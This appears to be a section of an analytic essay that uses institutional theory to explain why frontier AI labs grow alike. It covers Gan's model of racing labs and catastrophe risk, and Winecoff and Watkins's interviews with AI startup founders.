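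| | Likeness increases when... | Do AI labs meet the condition? | What the cases suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependence** | An organisation depends heavily on another, which it comes to resemble | Yes | Fits Google DeepMind, but OpenAI and Anthropic only weakly |
| | An organisation gets its resources from few sources, which it comes to resemble | Less than in 2023 | Does not fit OpenAI, which turned to business customers after adding suppliers besides Microsoft |
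| | A field relies on one source of support or several similar ones | Yes, by 2026 | Wrong order: the $20 plans came before the shared backers |
| | A field deals more with the state | Increasingly | Fits safety frameworks, but not Anthropic's military limits |
| **Uncertainty** | An organisation is unsure how to achieve its ends, so it copies others it thinks successful | For safety, yes; for prices, less so | Fits the frameworks, but labs also copied readily when they could see results |
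| | An organisation has ambiguous goals, so it copies others it thinks successful | Often | Fits OpenAI's broad purpose and Safe Superintelligence's narrow one |
| | A field has uncertain technology or ambiguous goals | Yes | Needs comparison with another field |
| **Professional ties** | An organisation relies on academic credentials when hiring | Probably, for researchers | Needs comparable hiring data |
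| | An organisation's managers take part in trade and professional associations | Yes, for some labs | Some support from the narrower transparency scores of Frontier Model Forum members |
| | A field becomes more professionalised | Partly | Fits the joint letter on pacing, but not product choices |
| **Field structure** | A field has few visible alternatives to copy | In early 2023, yes; less so by 2026 | Fits the rush to launch chatbots |
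| | A field becomes more structured | Yes | Mixed: safety procedures became more alike, but openness did not |

The predictions about dependence fit poorly, partly because they are about organisations coming to resemble their backers rather than their rivals. Rivals should grow alike only as a by-product, if they share a backer or have similar ones. SignalFire found that the labs' organisation charts were converging with those of big technology companies, which is some evidence that labs come to resemble their backers. But a lab that hires salespeople to sell software will look more like Microsoft whether or not Microsoft owns part of it.

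The predictions of the uncertainty theory are hard to distinguish from those of competition. According to DiMaggio and Powell, an uncertain organisation copies others it believes are successful, and a company looking for profit would copy the same ones. OpenAI's turn towards coding agents therefore fits both theories. They differ only in how much they assume OpenAI knew about the results, and it knew the sales but not the profits.

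Predictions about fields are also difficult to test because they compare more structured or more uncertain fields with others, and a single field can test them only by changing over time. The AI field has recently changed in a way that should make its organizations more alike. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the US President in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

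Five labs that disagree about ads, open weights and military work thus promised the same arrangement on the same day. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so the labs could easily set up similar committees and still behave differently.

### Objections to the institutional account

Competition alone may explain why the labs became alike, without the institutional mechanisms. Powell himself puts competition first, so it should be the default explanation. *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism* offers some support from another industry. It examines how companies chose auditors after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, and finds evidence of competitive exclusion but none of mimetic isomorphism.

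That result is a problem for both sides, however. Competitive exclusion predicts that organisations seeking the same resources will become less alike. If competition can make organisations either more or less alike, it is not enough to explain why the labs are similar.

Competition also explains little about choices between options that perform equally well. Bellé, Belardinelli and colleagues, in *On Iron Cages and Suboptimal Choices*, gave public employees such a choice between two systems. The employees tended to favour the one backed by coercive, mimetic or normative pressure. Public employees in an experiment are very different from executives with billions of dollars at stake. But a lab choosing between two safety frameworks faces a similar choice, because nobody can show which would prevent more accidents.

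The coercive mechanism may add nothing to resource dependence, the older theory about control over resources. Powell himself has acknowledged the resemblance.

The two theories differ in emphasis. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that resource dependence theorists study how an organisation strategically manages the partners it needs, while institutional theorists study expectations across a whole field, which people often follow without noticing. Resource dependence predicts that a lab with one supplier will look for others and limit their control. OpenAI and Anthropic both found more suppliers, and Anthropic gave Google and Amazon non-voting shares. Institutional theory predicts that a lab will do what outsiders consider proper even when those outsiders control little that it needs. The promises at the Seoul summit are the closest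 example, although the governments there could later regulate the companies. Resource dependence better explains how the labs deal with investors and suppliers.

In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein found that researchers using the theory favoured the mimetic mechanism without ruling out the others. Evidence that one organisation adopted a practice after another cannot establish imitation, because the same order of events could appear if an investor had put pressure on both, or if their managers had the same training.

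This criticism applies to all three practices for which mimicry is the leading explanation. The evidence for mimicry is best for safety frameworks. OpenAI published its own five months before the Seoul summit and well before California's law, so neither can have required it, and its later footnotes acknowledged Anthropic's work. OpenAI may still have expected regulation, and METR may have influenced both labs. For the open-weight models, Altman's remarks after R1 show that he was thinking about DeepSeek's success, but they don't show what he hoped to gain. For the private equity ventures, mimicry is little more than a guess.

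Beckert argues that power, attraction to a model, imitation and competition can each make institutions more alike or less alike, depending on the conditions. So better evidence about motives could prove that a pressure existed and still not be enough to predict its effect.

- Power works best when a strong outsider confronts institutions that have already failed. The United States could impose reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War partly because defeat had discredited the old institutions. Google's reorganisation of DeepMind was similar on a small scale, since ChatGPT had discredited Google's caution. The Pentagon had no such advantage over Anthropic, whose business was thriving.
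- An attractive model may not fit an organisation's other practices. Open weights suited Meta while it earned its money from advertising, but were harder to combine with selling access to models.
- Imitation can protect managers from blame, because they did what others would have done. But people also reject a model to show who they are, as German lawmakers did in the early twentieth century when they denounced a British-style estate tax as culturally alien. Anthropic's promise of an ad-free Claude also set it apart from OpenAI.
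- Competition makes companies alike when they sell standardised products and buyers mainly compare costs. When companies can offer different products, they tend to watch one another in order to find a niche.

A theory that allows both convergence and divergence can fit any case after the fact. The best remedy is to state in advance when each should occur, but Beckert admits that his conditions are "still relatively vague". They imply that labs should be most alike where customers compare prices for interchangeable work, and least alike where labs earn their income from different sources. Coding agents and advertising fit that expectation, but their outcomes are already known, so a fair test would use a practice that labs have not yet begun to adopt.

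### Common causes and missing labs

Labs can also become similar without responding to one another. If they all believe that larger models trained with more computing power will keep getting better, they must plan for higher computing costs, and so seek similar investors and customers. This could explain much of the similarity between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders had decided by 2017 that they needed far more money for computing, and Anthropic's first team had worked on scaling laws.

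Safe Superintelligence is greatly expanding its computing power with nothing to sell, which shows the limits of this explanation. Belief in scaling may determine how much money a lab needs, but not where the money comes from.

This belief in scaling may also be a result of institutional pressure rather than an alternative explanation. If each lab's own experiments support scaling, the common cause is technology. If labs adopted the belief because they were impressed by GPT-3, or because recruits from OpenAI brought it, it spread through imitation or professional norms. Both probably happened. If a lab abandoned scaling after disappointing results of its own while its rivals continued, that would show that evidence mattered more to it than convention.

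A field can also look more uniform because its unusual members have disappeared. Suppose five of ten labs sell products. If four of the other five close or are bought by larger companies, the share selling products rises from 50 to 83 per cent (five of six), although no surviving lab has changed.

Survivorship cannot explain why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic changed course, since all three survived. It may explain why they are the labs people study. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, so a lab that refuses to sell anything will usually fall behind the frontier, however good its research is. Studying only frontier labs therefore makes AI research organisations in general look more commercial than they are. To measure this bias, researchers would need to list every organisation that was pursuing general AI in, say, 2015 and follow them all, including those that closed.

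Competition causes some of this bias. A lab that closes because it cannot pay for computers is an example of the selection Hannan and Freeman described. A lab that sells itself to a larger company is a less clear case, since the buyer may want its staff more than its business.

### A model of racing labs

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to explain how fast competing labs develop AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent. The lab chooses the share for capability research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

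More capability research brings a lab to the end of the period sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. But speed also leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of them all. If there are *N* labs and lab *n* finishes after *T*ₙ months, its chance of winning the prize is

*p*ₙ = e^(−*κT*ₙ) / (e^(−*κT*₁) + … + e^(−*κT*_N)).

The number *κ* measures how much arriving early matters. If it is zero, every lab has the same chance. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

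Each lab has to decide whether another month of delay is worthwhile. Let *V* be the amount by which that month reduces the total hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Labs that set a common pace would accept the delay if *V* were at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount future income. A racing lab accepts it only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The other term is there because a lab that waits alone gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a prize worth half the total, the requirement is about 8.3 per cent a month, or 33 times what it would be under a common rule.

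| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed the research share, and chose *κ* so that racing labs would select that share. The model's results are the comparisons with the other rows, and they depend on how dangerous takeoff is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The prize then accounts for 44 per cent of the difference between racing and the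 common rule, down from 65 per cent. Both percentages are averages of two calculations, because the result depends on whether the prize is removed before or after making each lab count the full danger it adds.

In this version of the model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. This complicates Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, because its rivals would slow down too. With a smaller prize, however, they might respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

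Gan also finds that complete openness would end the race. If every lab published its research findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. The labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

Meta's open weights fall well short of this condition, because a finished model does not reveal all the research behind it. Even if labs published everything, a two-month delay would preserve some reward for speed. Zuckerberg valued even a two-month lead, and with Gan's value of *κ* it would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.16. Gan acknowledges that labs could keep some research private and that foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

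This model can help explain why labs hurry, but not why they resemble one another, because it assumes that they do. All its labs start with the same computing power, technology and possible rewards, and Gan looks for an outcome in which they make the same choice. The rewards also exclude income from customers, so labs that sell subscriptions, ads or nothing would all behave identically. Even the pace in the model is the speed of research, which can differ from how often a lab releases products.

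### How startups respond to pressure

The labs in Gan's model have no investors to persuade or regulators to satisfy. Winecoff and Watkins studied those relationships by interviewing 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American companies that used AI. They drew on Christine Oliver's argument that organisations can respond to institutional pressure in five ways: giving in, compromising, avoiding it, openly defying it or trying to control its source.

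The entrepreneurs complied most willingly when they agreed with what outsiders wanted. Most of them supported privacy law, and some protected users' data before the law required it. They were less happy with the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medical AI, which they found expensive and inconsistent. Some looked for loopholes, and one company abandoned products that the entrepreneur thought could save lives, partly because approval was difficult.

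Avoidance was common when entrepreneurs dealt with investors and customers. Many thought "AI" had no precise meaning but used the term because it made their companies look advanced. One described changing the company's accuracy measure to get a result above 90 per cent. If the correct answer was not among a model's top three guesses often enough, the company could count the top five instead. The entrepreneurs said that inside their companies they cared about careful data selection and realistic tests.

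Some founders resisted openly by turning down investors whose goals conflicted with their own, or by avoiding venture capital in favour of crowdfunding, which left them with more control. Winecoff and Watkins point out that these founders could resist because they had other ways to raise money. Anthropic also had other sources of money, on a far larger scale, when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

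The interviews also show that the startups described their products in the same inflated language but used varied methods, so they sounded more alike than they were. Many presented deep learning as a radical innovation, but most had adapted existing models from universities or large technology companies. This shared technology may have made their products more similar than their claims of originality suggested.

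These were small companies, and Winecoff and Watkins published the study before ChatGPT appeared. The entrepreneurs also had reason to describe their own work as rigorous and their competitors' as hype. Similar interviews at frontier labs could still provide evidence on questions that launch dates cannot settle, such as whether OpenAI released its open-weight models to match DeepSeek's prestige or to stop developers from leaving.
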